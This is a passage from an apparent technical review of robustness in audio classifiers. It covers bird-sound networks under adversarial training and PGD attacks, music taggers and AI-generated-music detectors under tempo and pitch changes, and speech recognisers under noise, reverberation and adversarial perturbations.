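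Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps more where the shift is larger. The rank correlation between the estimated shift and the gain, averaged over the two networks, was 0.75 for embedding training and 0.43 for output training. With only seven test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so this pattern is only suggestive. Heinrich and colleagues also don't report the spread of the scores, although they trained each configuration with five random seeds.

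All these measures depend on how the network ranks recordings or species. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* warns that the shift to soundscapes can also make confidence scores less reliable. A better ranking does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the bird is there.

### The same networks under attack

The improved networks still failed under strong attacks. Heinrich and colleagues ran ten-step PGD and measured the damage with the Performance Robustness Score:

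$$\mathrm{PRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\text{clean score}}{\text{score under attack}}\right),\ 1\right).$$

A PRS of 1 means no loss of average precision. If an attack halves the average precision, PRS is 0.37. If PRS is below 0.01, less than about 18% of the clean average precision remains.

| Attack and epsilon | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, output training | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, output training |
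|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Outputs, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Outputs, 0.05 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Embeddings, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Embeddings, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The networks trained with an epsilon of 0.1, but output attacks half that size defeated them. The attacks' stronger search probably explains much of this, since a network can learn to resist one large step and still be vulnerable to ten smaller ones. The PGD search used only one random start, so the true worst-case performance may be even lower.

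Output training gave much more protection against embedding attacks. It also made AudioProtoPNet's prototypes more stable. Under an attack with an epsilon of 0.1 that pushed recordings toward a randomly chosen prototype, output training raised a combined score for classification and stability from 0.27 to 0.65.

Better performance in the field therefore did not require strong worst-case robustness. The clearest example is AudioProtoPNet with embedding training, which had nearly the same mean score on field recordings as with output training (0.41 against 0.42). Under embedding attacks with an epsilon of 0.05, however, its PRS was only 0.09 with embedding training, compared with 0.56 with output training.

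### Where the gain may come from

Heinrich and colleagues chose epsilon on an eighth set of soundscapes, POW. Those results are the best clue to the cause of the improvement:

| Training epsilon | ConvNeXt, output | ConvNeXt, embedding | AudioProtoPNet, output | AudioProtoPNet, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
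| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Training with an epsilon of 0.001 already gave most of the gain. Even a ten-step embedding attack of that size left the ordinary networks' scores on POW practically unchanged, yet embedding training against single steps of the same size raised both scores by 0.07. The perturbed recordings can hardly have caused that improvement. In output training, raising epsilon from 0.001 to 0.1 added another 0.03, which may be due to the larger perturbations or may be partly chance.

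The weight perturbation is a more likely cause, because its limit does not depend on epsilon. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a method that perturbs only the weights and trains on natural inputs, yet makes image networks somewhat more robust to input attacks. The paper explains this with a layer that multiplies its input x by weights W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx, so a network that tolerates one kind of disturbance may tolerate the other. For birdsong, a flat loss could help in the same way if a new microphone or a distant call disturbs the layers much as a change of weights does.

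The consistency term may also act as a general regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting the focal recordings too closely. Its loss is not zero when the two outputs are identical but uncertain, so it can affect training even if δ has almost no effect.

Heinrich and colleagues trained their ordinary networks with the usual augmentations, so the comparison shows that adversarial training has a benefit beyond those. It does not show that the search for harmful perturbations was necessary, because they did not train a network with the weight perturbation alone, or with random noise of the same size as the attacks.

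Image studies show why adversarial training should be compared with training on random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training with Gaussian noise beat adversarial training overall on small corrupted photographs, although adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against each type of corruption, while Gaussian noise helped greatly against noise but did harm on digital and weather corruptions. The ranking can change with the strength of the noise and the number of training images that receive it, so a fair control for birdsong would need several noise levels.

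Heinrich and colleagues favour the explanation mentioned earlier, that adversarial training leads a network to rely on more robust features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* analyses when this can happen, using linear classifiers and artificial data. The data have one reliable feature and one misleading feature, which tends to accompany the label in the training data. An l-infinity attack can shift both features by the same amount. If the average signal is 1 in the reliable feature and 0.3 in the misleading one, with equal random spread, an attack of 0.2 reduces the signals to 0.8 and 0.1. The reliable feature loses a fifth of its signal, while the misleading one loses two-thirds.

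If the misleading feature is the easier one to classify, the attack can instead increase the classifier's dependence on it. The paper finds that l-infinity perturbations help over a broad range of conditions when the training data are moderately biased, but with extreme bias they help only if the reliable feature is easy to learn. Focal recordings could contain such biases, for instance if one recordist supplied most of the clips of a species, but Heinrich and colleagues did not measure this.

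They also did not test reverberation, time-stretching, pitch-shifting or any other change on its own. They leave reverberation, sensor differences and changing background noise for future work. The field results are therefore evidence that adversarial training helps under a mixture of natural changes, but they do not show which of those changes the networks handle better.

### A shortcut in the sampling rate

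A later study, *Rate-Agnostic Bioacoustics* (Ciapponi, Dal Rí and colleagues, 2026), isolated sampling rate as a misleading cue in animal recordings and removed it without adversarial training. The study trained a network to recognise 84 classes of marine mammals, birds, frogs and bats. The recordings had 60 different sampling rates, and the network could process each one at its original rate. All the bird recordings were sampled at 24 kHz, while the bat recordings averaged 273 kHz, so the rate was itself a clue to the animal.

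Ciapponi and colleagues then lowered the sampling rate of test recordings by 5% to 15%. They kept only recordings whose sound still fitted within the new frequency limit, so the calls lost almost nothing. The network's F1 score, averaged over classes, still fell by 0.291. After training with random rates between 0.75 and 1.05 times the original, the same change lowered the score by only 0.004. Judging by the published figures, this training also reduced the score at unaltered rates from about 0.90 to 0.87.

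## Music classifiers under changes of tempo and pitch

Musicians and listeners routinely change the tempo and pitch of recorded music. DJs match the tempos of two songs. Dugelay and colleagues cite nightcore, a genre of sped-up songs, and TikTok users who adapt music to their videos. To make music classifiers robust to such changes, researchers have mostly designed features that the changes cannot affect, trained on altered copies, or adjusted the classifier's decision threshold, rather than using adversarial training.

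### Testing with changes that should not matter

High accuracy on a music dataset does not prove that a classifier recognises the music, because the classifier may be relying on characteristics that merely accompany the dataset's labels. Sturm (2014) examined three leading music systems for this fault in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from the people asking the questions.

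The basic test is to alter a recording in a way irrelevant to its label and check whether the classifier's answer changes. According to *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014), the label determines which changes are irrelevant. For the label "vocals", slight stretching, pitch-shifting or equalisation is irrelevant, but adding a singer is not. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, note that slight, irrelevant changes can suddenly make successful systems useless and can reveal what those systems rely on.

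*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) analyses a neural network that sorted ballroom recordings into seven dances and labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. The network's input measures how closely a recording matches itself at various delays. Music that repeats every half second, for example, matches closely at a delay of 0.5 seconds. A pitch shift changes the recording and its delayed copy in the same way, so the match hardly changes, but stretching the recording by 5% moves the match to 0.525 seconds.

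Sturm altered each recording the network had labelled correctly, increasing the change by 1% at a time until the network mislabelled it. Pitch shifts of up to 16%, or about two and a half semitones, had little effect. Time stretches of at most 6% lowered accuracy to 14.3%, the level of guessing. Equally small stretches, chosen to correct the network's mistakes, raised accuracy to 100%. Changing only the tempo could make the network label every cha-cha in the test as a rumba (at about 96 beats per minute), a tango (130), a waltz (142) or a samba (146).

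Tempo is somewhat relevant to these labels because dance competitions prescribe it, allowing 120 to 128 beats per minute for a cha-cha and 124 to 132 for a tango. These ranges overlap, and several recordings in the dataset break the rules, so tempo does not define the dance. The network still seems to have relied on tempo much more than on rhythm. A simple classifier given only the tempo, halved or doubled for some dances, reproduced about as many of the labels as the network did.

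### Music taggers under the same changes

Won, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*, compared six networks that assign tags such as genres, moods and instruments. They altered only the test songs, in four ways:

- pitch shifts of one semitone up or down
- stretching by a factor of √2 in either direction, which turns 120 beats per minute into 85 or 170
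- dynamic-range compression
- white noise at mixing weights of 0.1 and 0.4, or SNRs of 19 and 3.5 dB if the noise is as loud as the music

One of their measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a given tag, the AUC is the chance that a song with the tag scores higher than a song without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On unaltered songs from the MagnaTagATune collection, the six networks had similar average AUCs, from 0.901 to 0.913.

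The networks' ranking changed with each alteration. The stronger noise reduced performance the most and dynamic-range compression the least. Harmonic CNN and short-chunk CNN performed almost equally well on unaltered songs, but Harmonic CNN performed better under every alteration except the stronger noise.

Musicnn was fairly robust to time stretching but relatively vulnerable to pitch shifts, although it was designed to be insensitive to pitch. It applies each filter at every height in the spectrogram, and the next layer keeps only the strongest response. Won and colleagues suspect that this step prevented the network from learning more general features. The mel scale may also contribute. Because it is only partly logarithmic, a pitch shift changes the spacing of a note's harmonics as well as their position, so their pattern no longer fits the filter exactly.

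### Why pitch-shifting hides generated music

The problem is clearest in detectors of AI-generated music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed real songs through decoders of the kind used in music generators, including the neural codecs Encodec and DAC. They then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the copies from the originals. The copies had the same musical content and bitrate as the originals, so the network had to learn the traces left by the decoders. It reached 99.8% accuracy.

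The researchers, who work at the streaming company Deezer, then altered the test songs in ways that the network had not met in training. The table averages the results over nine kinds of fake:

| Change | Fakes recognised | Real music recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Reverberation | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Time-stretching, up to 20% | 77.8% | 99.4% |
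| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 48.5% | 99.3% |
| Pitch-shifting, up to 2 semitones | 33.7% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 33.2% | 99.9% |
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 30.2% | 99.5% |
| AAC, 64 kbit/s | 17.3% | 99.7% |

After pitch-shifting, the network recognised only 1% to 3% of the fakes made with Encodec and DAC but more than 96% of the others, a difference that the average does not show. Afchar and colleagues suggest that the network labels a song "real" whenever it finds no familiar trace. Fine-tuning on the altered songs reliably restored high accuracy, though the researchers warn that there will always be another manipulation that the detector was not trained on.

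The traces that neural decoders leave in audio explain much of the table. A decoder builds the waveform in several upsampling steps, and each step adds narrow peaks at evenly spaced frequencies. For example, a layer that raises the sampling rate from 2 to 16 kHz adds peaks at multiples of 2 kHz. Their positions depend only on the decoder's architecture. Equalisation, reverberation and time-stretching leave the peaks in place, but pitch-shifting and speed changes move them.

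### A detector that finds the pattern after it moves

Dugelay and colleagues rely on the fact that a speed change only shifts the pattern of peaks along a logarithmic frequency axis. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Compute the spectrum of the song in frames of 16,384 samples and average it over time.
2. Convert the frequency axis to a logarithmic one with 1,920 bins per octave, or 160 per semitone.
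3. Subtract a smooth baseline, so that only the peaks remain, and normalise the result to get a fingerprint x.
4. Slide a learned pattern w along the fingerprint and compute how well they match at each offset k.
5. Use only the best match to decide whether the song is generated.

The last two steps are

$$z_k = \sum_f w_f\,x_{f+k}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\left(\max_k z_k + b\right),$$

where σ converts the result into a probability and b sets the decision threshold.

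Suppose a generator leaves peaks at 8 and 11.2 kHz and someone plays the song 1.25 times as fast. The peaks move to 10 and 14 kHz. They have moved by 2 and 2.8 kHz on a linear axis, but both have moved by 618 bins on the logarithmic axis. The learned pattern therefore matches again when shifted by 618 bins, and the detector can calculate the speed factor from this shift. For songs from the generator Suno v5, its estimates of the factor were off by 0.0004 on average.

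The invariance is imperfect because the detector examines only a limited band, from 5 to 16 kHz for Suno v5. When a song is played at 1.4 times its original speed, everything originally above 11.4 kHz, about 30% of the fingerprint, moves out of the band, so the best match is weaker than for the unaltered song.

The baseline is an earlier Deezer detector that gives each frequency on a linear axis one fixed weight. Dugelay and colleagues trained both detectors on 30-second excerpts from 5,000 generated and 5,000 human-made songs, either unaltered or at random speeds between 0.7 and 1.4. The results for Suno v5 were as follows:

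| Training songs | Test songs | Linear axis, AUC | Linear axis, F1 | Logarithmic axis, AUC | Logarithmic axis, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Unaltered | 0.946 | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.817 | 0.675 | 0.997 | 0.986 |

Even when trained only on unaltered songs, the logarithmic detector ranked nearly all the speed-changed fakes above the real songs. Its AUC was 0.977 for Suno v3.5 and 0.932 for Udio, two older generators.

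Augmentation raised the linear detector's scores on speed-changed songs but lowered its scores on unaltered ones. On speed-changed songs, it still scored far below the logarithmic detector. Speed changes can move a peak to anywhere between 0.7 and 1.4 times its original frequency, a range that covers many bins. A single set of fixed weights cannot represent invariance to such shifts, so augmentation cannot teach it.

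Dugelay and colleagues also plotted F1 against the speed factor for the detectors trained on speed-changed songs. The logarithmic detector's F1 stayed above 0.8 up to a factor of 1.5, slightly outside the training range. The baseline was worse at every speed except the original.

The detector's robustness is narrow. The team did not test it against equalisation, dynamic-range compression or codecs, and it needs retraining for every generator whose peaks lie in different places from those it was trained on.

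### A decision threshold in the wrong place

The detector had an AUC of 0.986 but an F1 of only 0.732, because AUC measures only how well it ranks generated songs above real ones, while F1 also depends on the threshold. Its precision was 0.993, so almost every song it flagged was generated. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it found only about 58% of the generated songs. The speed change had lowered their scores, though not to the level of real music.

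Pitch-shifting has the same effect, but stronger. The resampling step of a pitch shift moves the peaks, and the detector can follow them. The stretching step leaves the peaks in place but changes their strength, which weakens the best match. Even after training on speed-changed songs, the detector had an F1 of only 0.279 on pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs and found about 16% of the fakes, although its AUC was 0.963.

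For example, suppose the best match typically scores 10 for fakes and 2 for real songs, with the threshold at 6. If pitch-shifting lowers the fakes to 5 and leaves the real songs at 2, the detector misses nearly every fake. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would separate fakes from real songs again without retraining the pattern. Dugelay and colleagues suggest this kind of recalibration but did not test it. In practice, the detector has to use one threshold for both altered and unaltered songs, and a lower one may flag more songs by human musicians as fake.

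Recalibration works only if the classes remain separate. On pitch-shifted Udio songs the AUC was 0.811, which means the real song scored higher than the fake in about one in five random pairs. Changing the threshold cannot correct that ranking, so the fix must come from a better representation or further training.

Built-in invariance requires a formula for the change, such as a shift along the frequency axis, but covers the whole range that fits in the band. Augmentation requires only software that produces altered copies, though its coverage depends on the settings used and on the model. *Degradation-Invariant Music Indexing* (Mignot and Peeters, 2024) combines the two in a system for identifying songs. The system describes each two-second excerpt with 1,056 numbers designed to withstand changes such as stretching and pitch-shifting, then reduces them to 40 with a projection learned from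 degraded copies.

### Musical features instead of spectral peaks

*Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences in the music itself, such as the singing, audio effects and overall structure. Its detector, Sofia, combines five pretrained networks and weights them separately for each song. After training on songs from older versions of Suno and Udio, Sofia achieved an F1 of 0.972 on eight newer generators. CLAM, the strongest earlier detector in the comparison, achieved 0.787.

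They also tested fakes after pitch shifts of up to two semitones, stretching with factors between 0.8 and 1.2, and noise at an SNR of 20 dB. The table gives F1 scores:

| Detector | Unaltered | Pitch-shifted | Stretched | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia, all five networks | 0.972 | 0.871 | 0.959 | 0.894 |
| Sofia, two music networks only | 0.875 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.766 |
| CLAM | 0.787 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.699 |

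Two of these detectors appear to improve when the songs are pitch-shifted or stretched, probably because the altered songs came from only five of the eight generators. The full version of Sofia recognised about 90% of unaltered fakes from those five, weighting each generator by its share of the altered set. Its F1 of 0.959 on stretched songs implies that it recognised at least 92% of the stretched fakes, so stretching apparently did not harm its performance, but pitch-shifting and noise did.

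Comparisons between detectors are less reliable because CLAM and SpecTTTra, another detector, were apparently not tested on the same mixture of recordings. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that fakes made up at least 74% of CLAM's pitch-shifted test but at most 53% of SpecTTTra's.

Most versions of Sofia scored almost the same under pitch-shifting as under stretching, which suggests that they depended little on pitch itself. MuQ, one of the two music networks, is also robust in song identification. According to *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025), a fine-tuned version correctly identified the song in 96% of stretched excerpts, 94% of pitch-shifted ones and 87% of those with both changes. The rate fell to 63% when a filter removed low and high frequencies.

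Sofia can also adapt to a new generator without retraining its five large networks. Han and colleagues used 50 songs from Suno v5 to retrain only the small layers that combine and classify the features, which raised F1 on that generator from 0.802 to 0.986. The pretrained features already contained most of the necessary information.

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, collected 361,166 tracks to test 11 detectors, with variants altered by pitch and time shifts, codecs, noise and adversarial perturbations. They altered only generated tracks, so the variants cannot show whether a detector would also flag a human-made song after the same processing.

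### When augmentation does not teach robustness

Augmentation succeeded in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (Qin and Lerch, 2019). Qin and Lerch shifted songs by up to five semitones, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone, and gave them to a genre classifier. Accuracy peaked near every whole semitone and dipped halfway between, probably because most electronic instruments use the same standard tuning. A shift of a whole semitone moves every note to another standard pitch, but a shift of half a semitone moves it to a pitch that is rare in the training songs. The effect was weaker for genres with more acoustic instruments, whose tuning varies.

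Training on songs shifted in equally fine steps removed the dips and most of the decline at large shifts. Qin and Lerch warn that shifting the training songs by whole semitones, the usual practice, could leave the dips in place.

Ramires and Serra (2019), in *Data Augmentation for Instrument Classification Robust to Audio Effects*, had much less success. They trained a small network to recognise 11 families of instruments from single notes, either on the original notes alone or with an added copy of each note processed with one effect. On unprocessed notes, the ordinary network was 73.8% accurate. On processed notes, accuracy was as follows:

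| Effect in the test | Trained without the effect | Trained with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy distortion | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Reverberation | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Echo | 47.2% | 43.2% |
| Saturation | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| Chorus | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Pitch-shifting | 69.8% | 67.4% |
| Flanger | 70.5% | 70.0% |

Training with an effect improved accuracy only for distortion and chorus. Ramires and Serra give two possible reasons why the other effects did not help. The network had a single convolutional layer and may have been too small to learn from the extra data. They also used different effect programs for training and testing, so the network may have learned the sound of one echo program rather than echo in general.

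The second reason probably does not apply to pitch-shifting, for which Ramires and Serra name only one program. Like Qin and Lerch, they shifted pitch by fractions of a semitone, but in their study augmentation lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Network size is the more plausible explanation, because Qin and Lerch used a deeper network that had already been trained on a large music collection. Chance may also have contributed, since Ramires and Serra report only one result for each combination.

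Augmentation that helps a network with one task can hurt it on another. Insensitivity to pitch helps a genre classifier but makes the same features less useful for finding a song's key, and insensitivity to time stretching removes information about tempo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) proposes a training method to reduce this loss and tests it on tagging, key, pitch and tempo.

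## Speech recognition: natural and adversarial robustness come apart

Shah and colleagues tested the same large set of speech recognition models on both everyday changes and adversarial attacks, a comparison that most of the earlier cases lack. The model that was most robust to noise, rooms and changes of speed was far from the most robust to attacks. None of the models had adversarial training, so the result is about how the two kinds of robustness relate in ordinary models. A separate experiment, described at the end of this section, trained a recogniser against harmful perturbations and tested it on unfamiliar recordings.

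### Recognition as a series of classifications

A speech recogniser produces text by classifying small pieces of sound or text one after another. Some networks assign a character or a "blank" to each short frame of speech. Software then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "ss-t-oo-p" becomes "stop". Wav2vec 2.0, a network first trained on unlabelled speech, uses this method, which is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

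Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, generates its transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The probability of a transcript y for a recording x is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1},\, x).$$

Each factor is a classification that depends on the sound and the tokens already chosen, so one wrong token can lead to others. A recogniser of this kind sometimes outputs fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Extra words count as errors, so the word error rate can exceed 100%.

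### How Speech Robust Bench scores a model

The suite, whose ranges for noise, speed and pitch appeared earlier, contains 114 scenarios. Most of them alter clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks. Others use real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, or synthetic voices. Shah and colleagues measure degradation in each scenario as its word error rate minus the rate on clean speech.

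A plain average of these differences would depend mostly on the hardest scenarios, so they divide each one by an estimate of its difficulty. The estimate comes from the two automatic quality measures described earlier, PESQ and DNSMOS, rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The published figures fit the formula

$$\text{normalised degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{altered}} - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{difficulty}}.$$

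For example, accents raised the error rate of Whisper large-v2 by 3.7 percentage points, which became 11.2 after normalisation.

The weights can differ greatly between scenarios. A mild treble boost has a difficulty of 11.6, and raising the pitch by three semitones has a difficulty of 58, so five extra points of error would count as 43 for the treble boost and 8.6 for the pitch shift. The low weight for pitch is questionable because, as noted earlier, PESQ exaggerates the effect of pitch shifts.

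The suite also includes two kinds of attack, at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. In the utterance-specific attack, PGD computes a separate perturbation for each recording, using the model's gradients and the correct transcript. The utterance-agnostic attack adds one fixed perturbation to every recording. To find it, an algorithm goes through a separate set of sentences and adjusts the perturbation whenever it fails to change a transcript enough, clipping it to the permitted size after each adjustment. The algorithm stops once the perturbation works on a large enough share of the sentences. This attack is weaker, but it is more practical because the attacker does not need to know in advance what someone will say.

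Shah and colleagues do not normalise the attack results. Each model receives its own perturbations, so the difficulty scores would differ from model to model.

### The reversal and where it comes from

The table gives results for nine English recognisers. Lower is better in every column. Parakeet and Canary are from Nvidia. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, learns first from unlabelled speech.

| Model | Clean word error rate | Natural changes (normalised) | Utterance-specific attack (points) | Utterance-agnostic attack (points) |
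|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 33.5 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
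| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper large-v2 degraded least under natural changes, and wav2vec 2.0 large degraded most. But wav2vec 2.0 large did best under utterance-specific attacks, where its error rate rose by 22 points less than Whisper large-v2's. The rankings also differed between the two attacks, with Whisper base the most vulnerable model in the table to the utterance-specific attack and the least vulnerable to the utterance-agnostic one.

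The reversal is less general than these averages suggest. The full results separate audiobooks from TED talks, and they give the degradation under natural changes without normalisation, so every figure in the next table is in percentage points:

| Change | Whisper large-v2, audiobooks | wav2vec 2.0 large, audiobooks | Whisper large-v2, TED talks | wav2vec 2.0 large, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
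| Natural changes, average | 3.5 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 20.4 |
| White noise, 30 to 0 dB SNR | 3.5 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 24.7 |
| Utterance-specific attack, 40 to 10 dB SNR | 43.6 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 17.9 |
| Utterance-agnostic attack, 40 to 10 dB SNR | 3.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

Whisper's advantage under natural changes holds on both collections and does not depend on the normalisation. Its disadvantage under attack comes entirely from the TED talks. On audiobooks, the two models did equally well under the utterance-specific attack, and Whisper did much better under the other attack. In the Spanish tests, Whisper large-v2 did better than the large Spanish wav2vec model under both natural changes (11.9 against 49.7) and utterance-specific attacks (65.0 against 71.0).

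The other English models of the wav2vec and HuBERT families show the same pattern. Utterance-specific attacks raised their error rates by 50 to 61 points on audiobooks but only 14 to 24 points on TED talks. Shah and colleagues do not explain the difference. These models learned to transcribe from audiobooks, so there is no obvious reason why they should be harder to attack on talks. The attack's search may have worked badly on the talks, in which case the smaller increases are weak evidence of robustness.

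Comparing noise and attacks on the same model gives a firmer result. The strength of both can be measured by SNR, and at each of the four levels the attack was 10 dB quieter than the white noise. On audiobooks, Whisper lost 3.5 points to the noise and 43.6 to the attack, while wav2vec 2.0 large lost 28.2 and 44.3. Whisper's training evidently made it far more robust than wav2vec 2.0 large in the average case, but left it about as vulnerable in the worst case.

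The normalised averages cannot be compared in this way. Whisper's 13.0 is a weighted score and its 53.6 is a difference in error rates, so their ratio is meaningless. Only the ranking of models within each column can be compared.

The rankings also don't show what makes a model robust, because Whisper large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 large differ in almost every way. Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters and was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, compared with 317 million parameters and 960 hours for wav2vec 2.0. Shah and colleagues found that CTC models generally resisted attacks better than models that generate text one token at a time, but the CTC version of Parakeet was among the most vulnerable. Within most families, larger models were more robust. Models with fewer errors on clean speech also tended to be more robust, though this relationship was much weaker for attacks.

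There is therefore no sign of a general trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness. The results cannot show whether adversarial training would have harmed Whisper's noise tolerance or improved that of wav2vec 2.0.

### Fast and slow speech

Whisper large-v2 handled changes of speed well in tests by Shah and colleagues. On audiobooks, its error rate rose by an average of 1.6 points across all special effects, which included playback from half to double speed, pitch shifts of up to an octave, and milder effects such as bass and treble boosts. Canary, which then led a popular public ranking of recognisers, had a rise of 12.7 points on the same effects and was particularly sensitive to speed and pitch.

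Spontaneous speech is a harder test. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded three researchers with different accents as they summarised and discussed scientific papers. They then played the recordings at 1.5 times the original speed or added white noise. The table gives word error rates for the Australian and Indian speakers:

| Recogniser and speaker | Unaltered | 1.5 times speed | White noise |
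|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Australian | 18.2% | 26.0% | 22.5% |
| Phi-4, Australian | 8.6% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| CrisperWhisper, Australian | 5.1% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Whisper, Indian | 9.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4, Indian | 9.0% | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| CrisperWhisper, Indian | 4.1% | 17.1% | 9.5% |

Faster playback did more harm than noise in every row, and it removed the large lead of CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted for word-for-word transcripts. Part of that lead may be artificial, because Jin and colleagues produced the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and any of its mistakes that the editors missed would count as correct. There was only one speaker per accent, so the effect of an accent cannot be separated from that of the speaker's voice or normal pace. The noise level is given as −10 dB, which probably means that the noise was 10 dB quieter than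 the speech, since an SNR of −10 dB would normally do much more damage.

The pattern seems to be reversed for models that answer questions about speech. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested four audio language models, which combine a sound encoder with a language model, and found that they generally handled changes of speed better than noise. Fun-Audio-Chat was an exception, and its accuracy on dialects fell by 8.8% when the speech was fast. These accuracies are not comparable with word error rates, because a model can often answer a question correctly even if it misses a few words.

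Slowing speech down can even make it easier for a recogniser than unaltered speech. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) describes an experiment with sentences whose key words were easy to confuse with similar ones and hard to guess from context. Whisper got 21.4% of these words wrong at the original speed and 16.4% when the researchers stretched the whole sentence. A more selective change of timing, which had worked well for people listening in a second language, barely helped Whisper. The advantage of uniform stretching was only just statistically significant, and only in sentences with a single difficult word.

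### Noise and rooms in newer recognisers

Newer recognisers are fairly robust to reverberation and steady noise in read speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States reading prompts on mobile devices. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which passes encoded speech to a language model, had a word error rate of 4.7% on the unaltered recordings. The rate rose to 5.0% with a reverberation time of one second and to 7.4% with noise as loud as the speech. Under the same conditions, the rate for Whisper large-v3 rose from 7.8% to 8.4% and 12.1%. The older wav2vec 2.0 large had a rate of 32.2% on the unaltered recordings.

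The effect of reverberation varies with model size, at least within the Whisper family. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) tests five sizes of Whisper on clean audiobooks and reverberant copies of them. Reverberation raised the error rate by between 2.31 and 15.50 points, with the smallest increase for large-v3.

Missing sound reduced accuracy much more. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose to 33.9%. That is about the share of speech removed, so no recogniser could be expected to do much better without guessing the missing words. The models differed more in what they inserted in the gaps. Whisper often repeated the same phrase in a loop, and these loops made up 86% of its 51,797 inserted words. Recognisers built on language models inserted 38 times fewer words, although the Granite models, which compress the speech heavily before passing it to the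 language model, also tended to repeat phrases.

Average error rates can hide differences between groups of speakers. With noise at an SNR of 10 dB, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for speakers with Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers.

Conversation is still much harder than reading aloud. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, applied the same changes to read sentences and to spontaneous conversations. They tested seven systems, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. The average word error rates for English were as follows:

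| Change | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| GSM phone codec | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Short bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Reverberation, 0.4 to 1.6 s | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| G.711 phone codec | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Severe clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Microphone 4 to 16 m away | 15.8% | 26.0% |

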